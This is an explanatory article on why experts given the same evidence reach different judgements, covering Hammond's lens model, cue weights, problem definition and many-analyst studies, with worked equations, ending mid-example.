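# Why people given the same evidence reach different judgements

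## What it means to disagree on the same evidence

People disagree in judgement when they reach different conclusions from the same facts about a case. Doctors, judges, engineers, economic forecasters and people paid to rate the answers of AI systems do so routinely. Some of this disagreement comes from error or self-interest. Much of the rest comes from differences in how people turn evidence into a conclusion. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond (1917–2015) spent most of his career working out how to break those differences down into parts and measure them.

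For *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations* (2023), Licata, Viale and colleagues emailed the same file on 30 real breast-cancer patients to 16 oncologists at specialist centres in Italy and the United States. The file gave each patient's age and menopausal status, the type, size and grade of the tumour, its hormone-receptor levels, and its level of Ki67, a marker of how fast the tumour cells are dividing. The oncologists had to say whether each patient should have chemotherapy as well as hormone-blocking treatment. Patient 19 was a premenopausal woman of 41 with a 2.1 cm tumour of intermediate grade that had not reached the lymph nodes. Eight oncologists recommended chemotherapy for her and eight advised against it. Ten of the sixteen said they were uncertain, and none claimed to be absolutely certain.

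Patient 19 was one of the hardest cases in the set, but the oncologists split on many of the others too. On average, two oncologists disagreed about 27% of the patients, and the pair that disagreed most did so about more than half. One oncologist wanted chemotherapy for only 8 of the 30 patients and another for 23. The Italians and the Americans recommended it equally often, but recommendations varied with experience. Oncologists within two years of finishing their training recommended it in 62% of cases, compared with 44% for those with at least fifteen years of practice.

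An old explanation for such a split is that the experts are at fault. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that consensus is a necessary feature of expertise, so sharp conflict between supposed experts is a reason to doubt that they are experts. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, call this the traditional view and cite Hammond for its usual list of causes: incompetence, ideology and private interest (venality). Hammond's own starting point was that all three causes exist but are not enough to explain why experts disagree.

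Self-interest and ideology are poor explanations for the oncologists' disagreement. These were breast-cancer specialists answering an emailed form, and it is hard to see what any of them stood to gain from one answer or the other. Ideology is harder to rule out if the word can include a generation's habit of treating aggressively. Five of the six junior oncologists wanted chemotherapy for patient 19, against three of the ten seniors. But calling that gap ideology doesn't explain what the two groups saw differently in the same file.

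Many people still hold the traditional view. Dieckmann and colleagues asked 342 Americans about 56 expert forecasts, on subjects from crime to climate change. Participants who scored lower on tests of numeracy and reasoning perceived more dispute where they thought the experts were less competent. Those who said they knew the subject perceived more dispute where they suspected bias. Only the high scorers explained disputes partly by the complexity and randomness of the world, and they suspected bias as well. The survey measured beliefs about disputes, so it cannot settle what causes them, but it suggests that people readily look for fault in experts who disagree.

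### The lens model

Hammond took his main tool, the *lens model*, from his teacher Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked largely on perception. Brunswik began from the fact that people often need to know something they cannot observe directly, such as how far away a tree is or how ill a patient is. This true state or outcome is the *criterion*. People can observe *cues*, pieces of information that are related to the criterion but do not fully determine it. In Brunswik's diagram, lines fan out from the criterion on the left to a column of cues in the middle, then converge on the person's judgement on the right. The model is named for this pattern, which resembles light passing through a lens.

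Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a 1987 experiment in which Hammond and his colleagues asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways from ten cues, including lane width. The criterion was each highway's accident rate over seven years. The left side of the lens represents how closely a cue such as lane width is related to accidents. The right side represents how much that cue affects one engineer's judgement. An engineer judges well when the right side matches the left, but even a perfect match leaves some error, because a road with wide lanes can still be dangerous.

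Cues also overlap, and one can stand in for another. Two patients with the same illness may arrive with different symptoms, and a good clinician recognises the illness in both. Brunswik thought that people adapt to an uncertain world by learning to substitute cues in this way. Hammond added that this makes a clinician's reasoning hard to put into words, which is one reason to infer it from the clinician's judgements instead of asking. A person's *judgement policy* is the regular way they turn cues into judgements.

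Hammond first applied the lens model, which came from the study of perception, to clinical judgement in 1955. One of his students, Todd, had asked ten clinicians to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the patients' IQ scores served as the criterion. Hammond wrote one equation for how the four most valid cues related to IQ, and one for each clinician's use of those cues. Some clinicians relied on worthless cues, and others neglected good ones. He also fitted each clinician's equation to half of the patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgements of the other half. The median correlation between prediction and judgement was 0.85. This is strong evidence that the clinicians had policies in the sense just defined, that these policies were stable enough to carry over to new patients, and that they differed between clinicians.

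### From one judge to two

Another student, Herring, had asked clinicians to judge from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. Herring had no objective outcome to check their answers against, so the left side of the lens was missing. Hammond instead compared the policies of two of the clinicians, a medical doctor and a psychologist.

In 1965 Hammond made this comparison a subject of research. His extended lens model represents two people using the same cues to judge the same criterion. In the standard experiment, the researchers choose two participants who already hold different policies, or train them to do so, and do not tell them about the difference. The two then work through a series of cases together. Each gives a judgement, they discuss any disagreement until they reach a joint answer, and each privately reconsiders before learning the correct answer.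 The researchers ask them to co-operate, and neither gains by prevailing. Hammond called the disagreement that remains under these conditions cognitive conflict.

In 1975 Hammond, Thomas Stewart, Berndt Brehmer and Derick Steinmann brought this work together with the earlier studies of clinicians and of learning, under the name *Social Judgment Theory*. They intended less than the word "theory" suggests. Dhami and Mumpower describe it as a meta-theory, a framework that guides research without itself offering testable hypotheses about human judgement. An experiment can refute a particular claim stated in its terms, for example that two named doctors differ because one of them gives more weight to age, but not the framework itself. The framework should therefore be judged by whether such claims turn out to be true and useful. Fewer such claims are now made about conflict, since most of the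 lens-model experiments on it date from the 1960s and 1970s and researchers on group conflict have largely moved to looser measures.

The name "social judgment theory" causes confusion because an older and better-known theory shares it. That theory, which the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif set out with Carl Hovland in a 1961 book, is about persuasion. According to Sherif, people compare a message with the position they already hold, and the message is unlikely to persuade them if it falls in the range of positions they find objectionable. His theory has no cue weights or judgement policies. Hammond (1995), in *Origin of the Term "Social Judgment Theory"*, recalled that he had suggested the name because he then thought of himself as a social psychologist and wanted to distinguish his approach from Social Learning Theory. He learned only later, from his colleague Jeryl Mumpower, that Sherif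 had used it first. Hammond conceded the point and thought that no harm had come of it.

### Four sources of conflict

In Hammond's scheme, two people given the same cues can reach different judgements in four ways. Invented examples about the oncologists illustrate each one below.

People may differ in *cue weight*, which is how much a judgement changes when one cue changes and the others stay fixed. Two oncologists can agree that youth and a high Ki67 both favour chemotherapy, while one relies mainly on the patient's age and the other mainly on the marker. Licata and colleagues favour this explanation for their results, citing the "subjective weighting" of clinical features. It is plausible, but they designed their study to measure agreement and confidence, and any of the four sources of disagreement could produce an even split on one patient.

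People may differ in *function form*, the shape of the relation between a cue and the judgement. One oncologist's concern may rise steadily with Ki67, while another's barely changes until the marker passes some threshold, at which point the recommendation switches. These two could easily disagree about patient 19, whose Ki67 is 26%, even if both regard Ki67 as the most important number in the file.

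People may differ in their *organising principle*, the rule they use to combine the cues into one judgement. For example, someone who adds up the evidence will let a reassuring hormone-receptor level offset a worrying age, while someone who prescribes chemotherapy whenever any one feature looks alarming will prescribe it because of the age alone.

Finally, one or both may apply their own policy unevenly. *Cognitive control* is the correlation between a person's judgements and those predicted by that person's fitted policy, the equation that best reproduces the judgements from the cues. *Consistency* is how closely a person's repeated judgements of an identical case match. Consistency limits how high cognitive control can be, because no equation can fully predict an oncologist who judges the same file differently on Monday and on Thursday. But even a perfectly consistent oncologist may score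 low on control if the fitted equation has the wrong form for the rule he or she follows.

To compare two people, researchers fit a linear policy, which adds up weighted cues, to each person's judgements. The correlation between the judgements the two policies predict for the same cases is called *policy similarity*. One equation relates agreement to policy similarity and to each person's control, which is how consistently they apply their policy. Agreement alone is poor evidence that two people think alike. Two people with similar policies will still disagree if they apply them erratically, and two with quite different policies can give matching answers when the cues rise and fall together.

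Researchers can measure agreement without knowing who is right. For patient 19, nobody could fully know, because she would either have chemotherapy or not, and no one could observe both outcomes. Cases in studies like this have no usable criterion, so researchers can report agreement but not accuracy. Researchers who study error in organisations use the term *system noise* for the variation among different judges' judgements of the same case. People who build datasets for AI systems often create the missing criterion by asking several people to label an item and treating a single answer, often the majority's, as the *gold label*. An eight-to-eight split would leave no majority to use. The term *human label variation* covers differences among people's labels for the same item that need not be errors.

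### What counts as the same evidence

The scheme is meant for people who have the same evidence, and many everyday disputes are not like that. If one doctor has seen a scan that the other has not, the quickest remedy is to share the scan. If a hospital gains financially from one treatment, the remedy lies in the incentives. Comparing cue weights would be a waste of time in either situation. Hammond did not think that interests were unimportant, but he and Janet Grassia pointed out in 1985 that people dispute many things besides "who gets what", among them what is true, what will happen and what ought to be done. (Questions of fact and questions of value need separate treatment.)

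Research in Hammond's tradition uses written cases to hold the evidence constant. *Risk assessment and decision making about in-labour transfer from rural maternity care* takes this approach on the grounds that no two real clinical situations are ever the same, whereas a written case gives every participant identical information. Written cases are less realistic, however, because they cannot reproduce the stress of the real decision.

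People can have the same information and still have little of it. About two weeks after the first round, Licata and colleagues gave all 16 oncologists one more cue, the result of a genomic test that estimates the risk of recurrence. The average share of patients on whom two oncologists disagreed fell from 27% to 7%. For patient 19, 14 of the 16 now recommended chemotherapy. The oncologists all had the same information as each other in both rounds, but nearly all of them trusted the new cue, which left less room for their policies to differ. The study had no outcome data, so it could not show whether the recommendations also became more accurate.

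Identical files are not quite enough for comparing experts in this way. In 1996, Mumpower and Stewart set three conditions: the experts must share the same problem definition, information and organising principles.

Hammond lists organising principles among the causes of conflict, but the condition on them is needed because weights are comparable only between people who combine the cues by the same rule. Suppose one oncologist adds up the cues while another reacts to any single alarming feature. A researcher can fit a weighted sum to both sets of answers and get weights for both, but the second oncologist's weights will not describe how that oncologist judges. The apparent difference in weights would come from the difference in rule. The researcher therefore has to check the rule first and report any difference in rule as the finding. Hammond admitted in 1996 that he had overemphasised multiple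 regression, the usual technique for fitting such sums, and that the lens model does not require it.

Giving people the same information is also harder than it sounds. The oncologists all had the same file, but the Italians and the Americans used guidelines from different professional bodies, and any of them could consult a risk calculator. They also brought their own *mental models*, their beliefs about how the disease works and how the evidence in the file came about. A doctor who thinks laboratories measure Ki67 unreliably will interpret "26%" differently from one who trusts the figure.

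The *problem definition* is what a judge takes the question to be: the quantity at issue, the population, the time span and the purpose. Licata and colleagues asked whether chemotherapy was indicated. One oncologist could take "indicated" to mean that chemotherapy would lower the risk of recurrence at all, and another that it would lower the risk enough to justify the side effects in a 41-year-old woman. The two could agree about every cue in the file and still give opposite answers.

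## Answering different questions: how the problem is defined

Short questions leave out details, and people fill them in without noticing, as the oncologists may have done with the word "indicated". Two invented doctors, Ames and Boyd, disagree about whether a new arthritis painkiller is safe. They have read the same trial reports and believe every figure in them. In these reports, 1,000 adults who take the drug for a year suffer 9 more stomach bleeds than 1,000 adults who take nothing. Each row of the table changes one part of that statement. All the figures are invented and are per 1,000 patients.

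| What "Is it safe?" leaves open | Ames's reading | Boyd's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Liver damage: no extra cases | Stomach bleeds: 9 extra |
| Population | Patients under 65: 2 extra bleeds | Patients over 80: 30 extra bleeds |
| Time span | Three months of use: 1 extra bleed | Five years of use: 40 extra bleeds |
| Comparison | The older painkiller: 15 fewer bleeds | No painkiller: 9 extra bleeds |

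Ames can call the drug safe and Boyd can call it unsafe, and each can be right about the thing he or she has in mind. Two readings of each of the four gaps already make sixteen different questions out of one sentence. Another trial would not settle this dispute, because neither doctor doubts the existing ones. Someone has to ask them what harm they mean, to whom, over how long and compared with what. Statisticians call a quantity specified this fully an *estimand*. (How many bleeds are too many is a question of values, and it stays open even after the doctors agree on the estimand.)

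Nutrition advice has many real examples. One headline warns that coffee is bad for the heart, and another reports that it prevents type 2 diabetes. Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why do experts disagree?* that these two claims are logically consistent. A reader deciding whether to drink coffee still sees a conflict, because the question "Is coffee good for me?" covers both.

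### Why cue weights mislead when the questions differ

Hammond's four sources of conflict do not include differences in how people define the problem. His scheme starts with two people judging the same criterion, so it assumes that they understand the question in the same way. Mumpower and Stewart cover this source with their condition that experts share a problem definition. As Deroover and colleagues summarise their argument, experts have to decide how to define a problem as well as how to organise the information about it. If they see the problem differently, they may then use different methods, interpret the findings differently and reach different conclusions.

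The condition matters because a cue weight relates a cue to a particular judgement. Suppose a researcher gives Ames and Boyd the files of 40 patients, each listing age, blood pressure and any history of ulcers, and asks how safe the painkiller would be for each patient. Ames takes this to mean the risk of a heart attack, while Boyd takes it to mean the risk of a stomach bleed. The researcher fits a policy to each doctor's answers and finds that ulcers have a large weight for Boyd and almost none for Ames.

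The different weights do not show that the two doctors disagree about the importance of ulcers. If both had rated the risk of a bleed, they might have given ulcers the same weight. The researcher has compared a weight for predicting one thing with a weight for predicting another, and the difference between them measures nothing about the doctors' beliefs. The researcher could also report an agreement that does not exist, because Ames and Boyd may give age the same weight while thinking of different harms. The fitted equations would not reveal either error, so the researcher has to ask the doctors how they understood the question before fitting anything.

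### Problem definition in a taxonomy of disagreement

Deroover and colleagues wanted to list all the reasons why experts disagree, mainly to help the public make sense of conflicting health advice. They drew up categories from the literature and revised them after interviewing experts. Their final list has ten causes in three groups. Two causes, competence and motivation, concern the expert. Four concern the information: the type of evidence, whether the expert has access to it, ambiguity about the input, and ambiguity about the outcome. The other four concern uncertainty: doubt about whether an expert's field is relevant, human judgement about the structure of the problem, randomness in the world, and the fact that scientists keep revising what they know.

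Mumpower and Stewart treat problem definition as a single idea, but it falls under three of the ten headings used by Deroover and colleagues. The first, input ambiguity, is uncertainty about what *x* is in a claim that "*x* causes *y*". For example, researchers who want to know whether wine is harmful must decide whether studies of alcohol in general count, given that wine has other ingredients and people often drink it in moderation with food. Outcome ambiguity is the same uncertainty about *y*, and it is common when *y* is broad, such as health or wellbeing. The third heading is the judgement about problem structure, for which Deroover and colleagues cite Mumpower and Stewart.

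Splitting the idea up is useful because "What do you mean by *x*?" and "What do you mean by *y*?" are easier to ask than "How do you define the problem?" But there are no separate headings for population, time span and comparison, any of which can reverse the answer about the painkiller. The headings also overlap, since someone who studies alcohol when the question was about wine has arguably chosen both a different input and a different problem.

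The experts Deroover and colleagues interviewed often named outcome ambiguity as one of the hardest causes for people to understand. When asked which causes were most important, they chose competence, motivation and the type of evidence more often than outcome ambiguity. These rankings are only suggestive because the interviewers picked a small group for its expertise. A list of possible causes also cannot show how much disagreement each one produces.

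### One dataset, many teams

Better evidence on that comes from *many-analyst studies*, in which organisers give many research teams the same data and question and compare their answers. The teams have little to gain from any particular result.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs. To make the results comparable, the organisers expressed each one as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin divided by the odds for players with the lightest, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

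The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, but most were close together, with 22 of the 29 between 1.10 and 1.48. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to give dark-skinned players more red cards, and the other nine found no significant difference. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, which are the other facts about players and referees that an analyst holds constant.

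Silberzahn and colleagues could explain little of the spread in the teams' results. The more expert teams had a slightly higher median estimate than the others (1.39 against 1.30), but their estimates varied about as much. Teams whose methods their peers rated highly got much the same results as teams with lower ratings. The team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data correlated only weakly with their results (0.14), although 29 teams are too few to rule out a moderate link.

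In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a similar study of functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had performed a task involving risky decisions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that each team tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region was significantly active in relation to a particular feature of the task. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* adds that no two teams processed the scans the same way.

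The teams nearly agreed on some hypotheses and disagreed widely on others. According to the shares listed in *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on brain imaging, 59 of the 70 teams answered yes to one hypothesis, while about 4 answered yes to each of the three with the fewest yes answers. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the teams answered yes to each of the other five. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tried to explain the differences, but later researchers judged that they had little success.

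To improve on earlier work, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, recorded every step of every team's work. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams had survey answers from 31 countries between 1985 and 2016, together with figures on immigration. Most teams ran many statistical models, and 71 teams produced a total of 1,253 models with usable results. A little more than half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive.

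The teams were just as divided in their 89 written conclusions. In 54 they rejected the hypothesis, in 23 they supported it, and in 12 they concluded that it could not be tested with these data. Breznau and colleagues identified 107 decisions that at least three teams made, such as which survey question to use and how to allow for differences between countries. These decisions explained 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2%, and in all 95.2% remained unexplained.

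In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), 38 teams analysed the same data from a technique that measures brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. At least 80% of the teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about a group of participants, but they split 58% to 42% on one of the others. The study linked reproducibility to researchers' experience, whereas expertise made little difference in the football and immigration studies. All four studies found disagreement, but its extent depended heavily on the field and the hypothesis.

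### Were the football teams answering one question?

In 2021 the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl offered an explanation for the football results. They concluded from the teams' reports that the teams had been answering at least four different questions. Many readers had instead taken the results as proof that data analysis is arbitrary and that findings depend on who does the work. Silberzahn and Uhlmann had encouraged this reading in 2015, when they wrote that "taking any single analysis seriously could be a mistake".

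Some teams took the wording literally and measured the raw gap in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Most tried to measure discrimination, meaning the gap that remains between players who are alike in every other relevant way. A third group looked for the best predictors of red cards and checked whether skin tone was among them. The rest knew that 28 other teams were working on the same data, so they explored unusual methods to add something new.

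The difference between the raw gap and discrimination is easy to see in the equations. To measure the raw gap, an analyst fits

red card = α + β × skin tone + error.

To measure discrimination, the analyst adds control variables:

red card = α\* + β\* × skin tone + γ × (other differences between the players) + error.

Here β is the raw gap and β\* is the gap among otherwise similar players. They will usually differ if the controls are related to both skin tone and red cards. Suppose dark-skinned players were more often defenders, and defenders get more red cards. Part of β would then reflect the positions people play, and β\* would exclude that part. If one team reports β and another reports β\*, both can be right, but comparing their numbers is the same mistake as comparing Ames's weight for ulcers with Boyd's.

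Auspurg and Brüderl then tested how much the results would have varied if every team had studied discrimination. They listed the choices that seemed reasonable for that question, such as whether to control for a player's age, weight, position or club, and whether to sort positions into 5 categories or 12. They then ran all 486 combinations, a method known as *multiverse analysis*. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams. All 486 estimates were above 1. An independent multiverse analysis by Young and Stewart, which allowed more kinds of model, produced a similar pattern.

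This is good evidence that analysts who share a precise question and a reasonable set of controls will get similar answers from these data, but weaker evidence that the ambiguous wording caused the original spread. To test that directly, Auspurg and Brüderl would have had to sort the 29 teams by question and compare the variation within groups to the variation between them. They did not try, because most teams had not stated their question clearly enough. They could identify only ten teams that had certainly studied discrimination, and the standard deviation among those was 0.10.

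The published estimates give two more reasons for caution. Much of the difference between 0.45 and 0.06 comes from two teams, whose odds ratios were 2.88 and 2.93. The standard deviation among the other 27 is about 0.18. Auspurg and Brüderl attribute such outliers to the exploring teams, but a team that tries an unusual method may still be asking the same question about referees. Also, one of the 486 models controlled only for the number of games, so it measured the raw gap, and its estimate fell within the same narrow range as the others. Confusing the raw gap with discrimination therefore cannot have changed the answer much in this dataset, even though the two differ in principle.

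The rest of the spread probably came from the search for predictors, unusual methods and mistakes. Auspurg and Brüderl mention that the football project had no strict peer review and that some teams were inexperienced. They also admit that their own 486 models left out errors in coding and data preparation, which would make results vary more in real research. Silberzahn and colleagues had found no sign that teams with poorly rated methods produced the unusual results. But the raters may have had different questions in mind when they judged whether a method was suitable, which would make that check less informative.

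Analysts who agree on the question can still share a wrong answer. Auspurg and Brüderl doubted their own estimate of 1.28 because the data did not include, for example, the exact minutes each player spent on the field or how often he committed fouls. They calculated that a missing variable only weakly related to both skin tone and red cards would make the result statistically insignificant. They also found that darker-skinned players were less likely to receive yellow cards. Someone who asks whether referees are "harder on" dark-skinned players would therefore get opposite answers from the red-card and yellow-card data.

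### The immigration study and its critics

Engzell (2023) raised a similar objection to the immigration study in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, arguing that the teams tested "not one but several hypotheses". Immigration could mean the share of immigrants in the population or the change in that share. Support for social policy could mean the answer to any of six survey questions, on matters as different as jobs, health care and pensions. Some models compared countries with each other, and others followed countries over time. Engzell thought it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied.

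The teams' own behaviour partly supports him. Sixteen of them treated the two measures of immigration as separate tests of the hypothesis and submitted a conclusion for each, which is why 73 teams produced 89 conclusions. Engzell also noticed that the headline figure combines variation between teams with variation within them. Most of the variation in the 1,253 results was between models run by the same team, and a team can get different results for pensions and for jobs without disagreeing with another team.

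In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had already accounted for which measures each team used, and that broad variation remained. Differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variation, a share they considered far from trivial because those differences led to the opposing conclusions. The identified decisions and the teams' characteristics left 82.4% of this between-team variation unexplained.

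The 95.2% figure is a poor measure of how much researchers disagree, since most of the variation it describes is not between researchers. But the choice of survey question and immigration measure does not explain the variation between teams, at least not in any way that Breznau and colleagues could detect. They tried thousands of combinations of decisions and could not explain much more of it. Some teams also drew different conclusions from similar numbers. The share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Teams may also have defined the problem differently here, because the organisers had not specified how many tests had to come out negative before a team should say the data supported the hypothesis.

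### Telling an ambiguous question from a difference of method

One way to check whether two analysts have answered the same question is to write out exactly what each is trying to estimate and ask whether both answers could be true. A raw gap of one size and a discrimination effect of another can both be true, so analysts who report them have answered different questions. If two analysts both want to measure discrimination, but one sorts players' positions into 5 categories and the other into 12, they are using different methods to answer the same question, and if their answers conflict, at least one is wrong.

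The same choice can belong to either kind of disagreement. Six of the teams analysing the football data controlled for the number of goals a player had scored. This is sensible for a team that wants to predict red cards as well as possible, but it is a mistake for a team measuring discrimination, because a player who has been sent off has less time to score, so goals are partly a result of red cards. Judging whether the control is right therefore requires knowing what the team was trying to find out.

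Analysts who agree on the question can still make different choices because they disagree about how football works. For example, Auspurg and Brüderl could not decide whether a study of discrimination should control for a player's club. It should if clubs teach different styles of play, but perhaps not if the best clubs discriminate when hiring and tend to hire players who avoid red cards. Including the club lowered the odds ratio by about 0.12 on average, the largest effect of any single choice.

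The brain-scan study comes closest to isolating differences in method. Its organisers named the brain region and task feature in every hypothesis, which left the teams much less to interpret than the football question did. The teams still split 26 to 44 on one hypothesis. A precise question evidently does not guarantee agreement when the analysis involves enough steps. Some of that split may come from the yes-or-no format, since two teams with nearly identical results on either side of the significance threshold would have to give opposite answers.

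No one knows how much disagreement would disappear if organisers always specified the estimand. Breznau and Rinke acknowledged in 2023 that evidence was lacking, and called on future many-analyst studies to examine the question. One way to do this would be to randomly assign teams a loosely worded question or a fully specified one, give them all the same data, and compare the spread of results in the two groups.

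## Giving the same information different weight

Two people can agree on the exact question, read the same file and still rely on different parts of it. A researcher cannot tell from one case whether they do. An oncologist who recommends chemotherapy for a 41-year-old woman with a Ki67 of 26% may be reacting to her age, the marker or both. To find out, the researcher needs the oncologist's judgements of many patients, including young ones with a low Ki67 and old ones with a high Ki67.

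### How to estimate a judgement policy

Dhami and Mumpower explain the method with a 2001 study of bail, in which Dhami and Ayton asked 81 British judges what they would do with a series of defendants. To decide which cues to include, the researchers read the research on bail and the legal guidelines, interviewed judges and watched hearings. They chose nine, among them the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's ties to the community. They then wrote 41 cases in which the nine cues varied while background details, such as the length of the adjournment, stayed the same. For each case the judges chose between unconditional bail, bail with conditions and custody.

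The next step is to find the equation that best reproduces one person's answers. Researchers have traditionally used multiple regression for this. If the judgements are numbers, such as ratings of risk from 0 to 100, the equation is

judgement = constant + b₁ × (cue 1) + b₂ × (cue 2) + … + error.

The software finds the constant and the weights (b₁, b₂ and so on) that minimise the sum of the squared errors over all the cases. Researchers fit a separate equation for each person because an average equation for the group might not describe anyone in it.

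The raw weights are hard to compare because the cues come in different units, such as years for age and centimetres for tumour size. Researchers therefore usually *standardise* the cues and the judgements, expressing each value as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. A standardised weight of 0.5 means that the judgement rises by half a standard deviation when the cue rises by one standard deviation and the other cues stay the same.

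In this equation, the judgement changes in a straight line with each cue. To find the function form, a researcher plots the judgements against each cue and looks for a bend. Adding the square of the cue to the equation, with its own weight, lets the line curve. If that weight is negative, the judgement can rise to a peak and then fall. This shape would be expected if a doctor, for example, thinks that very low and very high blood pressure are both bad for a patient.

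Finally, the researcher tests the equation on cases not used to fit it. Dhami and Ayton set aside seven of their 41 cases for this check and used another seven as repeats to measure consistency, leaving 27 to fit the equation. An equation with nine weights can fit 27 cases quite well by chance, and a chance fit does not help predict new cases. Todd's study of clinicians used a stricter test, holding back half of its 78 patients.

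The regression equation summarises what a person's answers depend on. A quite different mental process might produce the same answers, so a good fit does not mean that people do regression in their heads. Berndt Brehmer, one of the founders of Social Judgment Theory, complained in 1979 that people often misunderstood this.

### Different cues from the same file

Ignoring a cue gives it a weight of zero, so choosing different cues is an extreme case of weighting them differently. Todd's clinicians relied on different Rorschach scores, but as a group they estimated IQ about as well as the scores allowed. Estimates from an equation using the four most valid scores correlated 0.479 with the patients' IQs, and the median clinician's estimates correlated 0.470. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, the median correlation rose to 0.64, so the patients' words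 evidently contained useful information that the four scores did not.

*Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks* (Hammond and Lusk, 1991) reprints a 1989 weather forecasting experiment by Thomas Stewart and colleagues. Seven research meteorologists saw descriptions of 75 radar scans of storms. For each one, they gave the probability of hail within 30 minutes and, separately, the probability of severe hail. Every description had the same six cues: the strength of the radar echo low in the storm, its strength at middle height, whether the echo had a sharp edge, whether the storm tilted, how fast it was rotating, and whether the radar showed a pattern typical of hail.

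Stewart and colleagues fitted an equation to each forecaster's probabilities. They included squared terms for the two echo strengths and for rotation, because most forecasters' probabilities rose faster at the high end of these scales. They then rescaled each forecaster's weights to add up to 1. Three of the seven forecasters had the following weights for hail of any size.

| Cue | Forecaster A | Forecaster E | Forecaster F |
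|---|---|---|---|
| Echo strength, low level | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Echo strength, middle level | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Sharp edge | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Tilt | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Rotation | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Hail pattern | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Forecaster E relied mostly on the middle-level echo, F relied mostly on rotation and the low-level echo, and A spread the weight over several cues. The contrast was sharper for severe hail, where E's only weight that differed significantly from zero was for the middle-level echo (0.68), while F had five such weights.

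However, a weight that is not statistically significant may still be real. E was the least consistent of the seven on severe hail and gave some identical scans very different probabilities the second time, which makes small weights harder to detect. Dhami and Mumpower report from reviews of this research that fitted policies contain three cues on average. That average calls for the same caution, because although some people probably do ignore most of the file, others may use more of it than can be detected from a few dozen cases.

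Simple weighted sums fit expert judgements well in other fields too. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments and Treatment Decisions for Acute Otitis Media in Children* (1998), González-Vallejo, Sorum and colleagues asked 32 paediatricians how likely it was that each of 32 children described on paper had a middle-ear infection. A weighted sum of the children's histories and examination results accounted for at least 76% of the variation in each paediatrician's answers. For the hail forecasters, the figure was between 80% and 92%.

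### The two-judge equation

Once two people each have a fitted policy, one equation divides their agreement into parts. Hammond and his colleagues devised it in 1964 to compare a person with the environment, and Ledyard Tucker simplified it the same year. With a second person in place of the environment, it is

r_A = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²).

The symbols have these meanings:

- r_A is agreement, the correlation between the two people's actual judgements of the same cases.
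- G is policy similarity, the correlation between the two fitted policies' predictions.
- R₁ and R₂ are the two people's cognitive control, or how well each person's own policy predicts his or her judgements.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the parts of each person's judgements that the fitted policy fails to predict.
- √(1 − R₁²) and √(1 − R₂²) are the sizes of those leftovers, as a fraction of the spread in each person's judgements.

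The first term is the agreement that comes from the fitted policies. It is largest when both people follow their policies perfectly, and it shrinks when either does not. The second term is the agreement that comes from anything the two share outside the equations, such as a cue the researcher left out or a non-additive rule that both follow. It is usually small. If R₁ and R₂ are both 0.9, the two square roots multiply to 0.19, so even a C of 0.5 would add less than 0.1 to the agreement.

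Because r_A is a correlation, it measures whether two people rank the cases alike and is not affected by a constant difference between their judgements. In the hail study, the correlation between forecasters D and E was 0.84 for hail of any size, but the published bias scores imply that D gave hail an average probability of about 50%, while E's average was below 25%. (Hail followed 15% of the scans.) A difference like this appears in the constant of each person's equation, not in the weights. It could explain much of the gap between the oncologist who wanted chemotherapy for 8 patients and the one who wanted it for 23.

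### A worked example

Suppose Ames and Boyd, the two doctors who disagreed about the painkiller, now both rate each patient's risk of a stomach bleed. They have three standardised cues: the patient's age, number of past ulcers and number of other medicines. Ames weights them 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and Boyd weights them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

If the three cues are uncorrelated, G takes two steps to work out. First multiply Ames's weight for each cue by Boyd's and add the results:

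(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.48.

G is 0.48 divided by the spread of the two sets of predictions. Each doctor's squared weights add up to 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.84, so G is 0.48 ÷ 0.84 = 0.57.

Now suppose that each pair of cues has a correlation of 0.6, as might happen in a clinic where older patients tend to have had more ulcers and to take more medicines. Ames's weight for age now overlaps with Boyd's weight for medicines, because a patient who is high on one is usually high on the other. The calculation therefore has to include each of Ames's weights multiplied by each of Boyd's weights for the other cues, and then by 0.6. Adding these products brings the top of the fraction to 1.368, and the same adjustment brings the bottom to 1.512, so G is 0.90.

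If both doctors have a cognitive control of 0.9 and C is zero, their agreement is G × 0.9 × 0.9.

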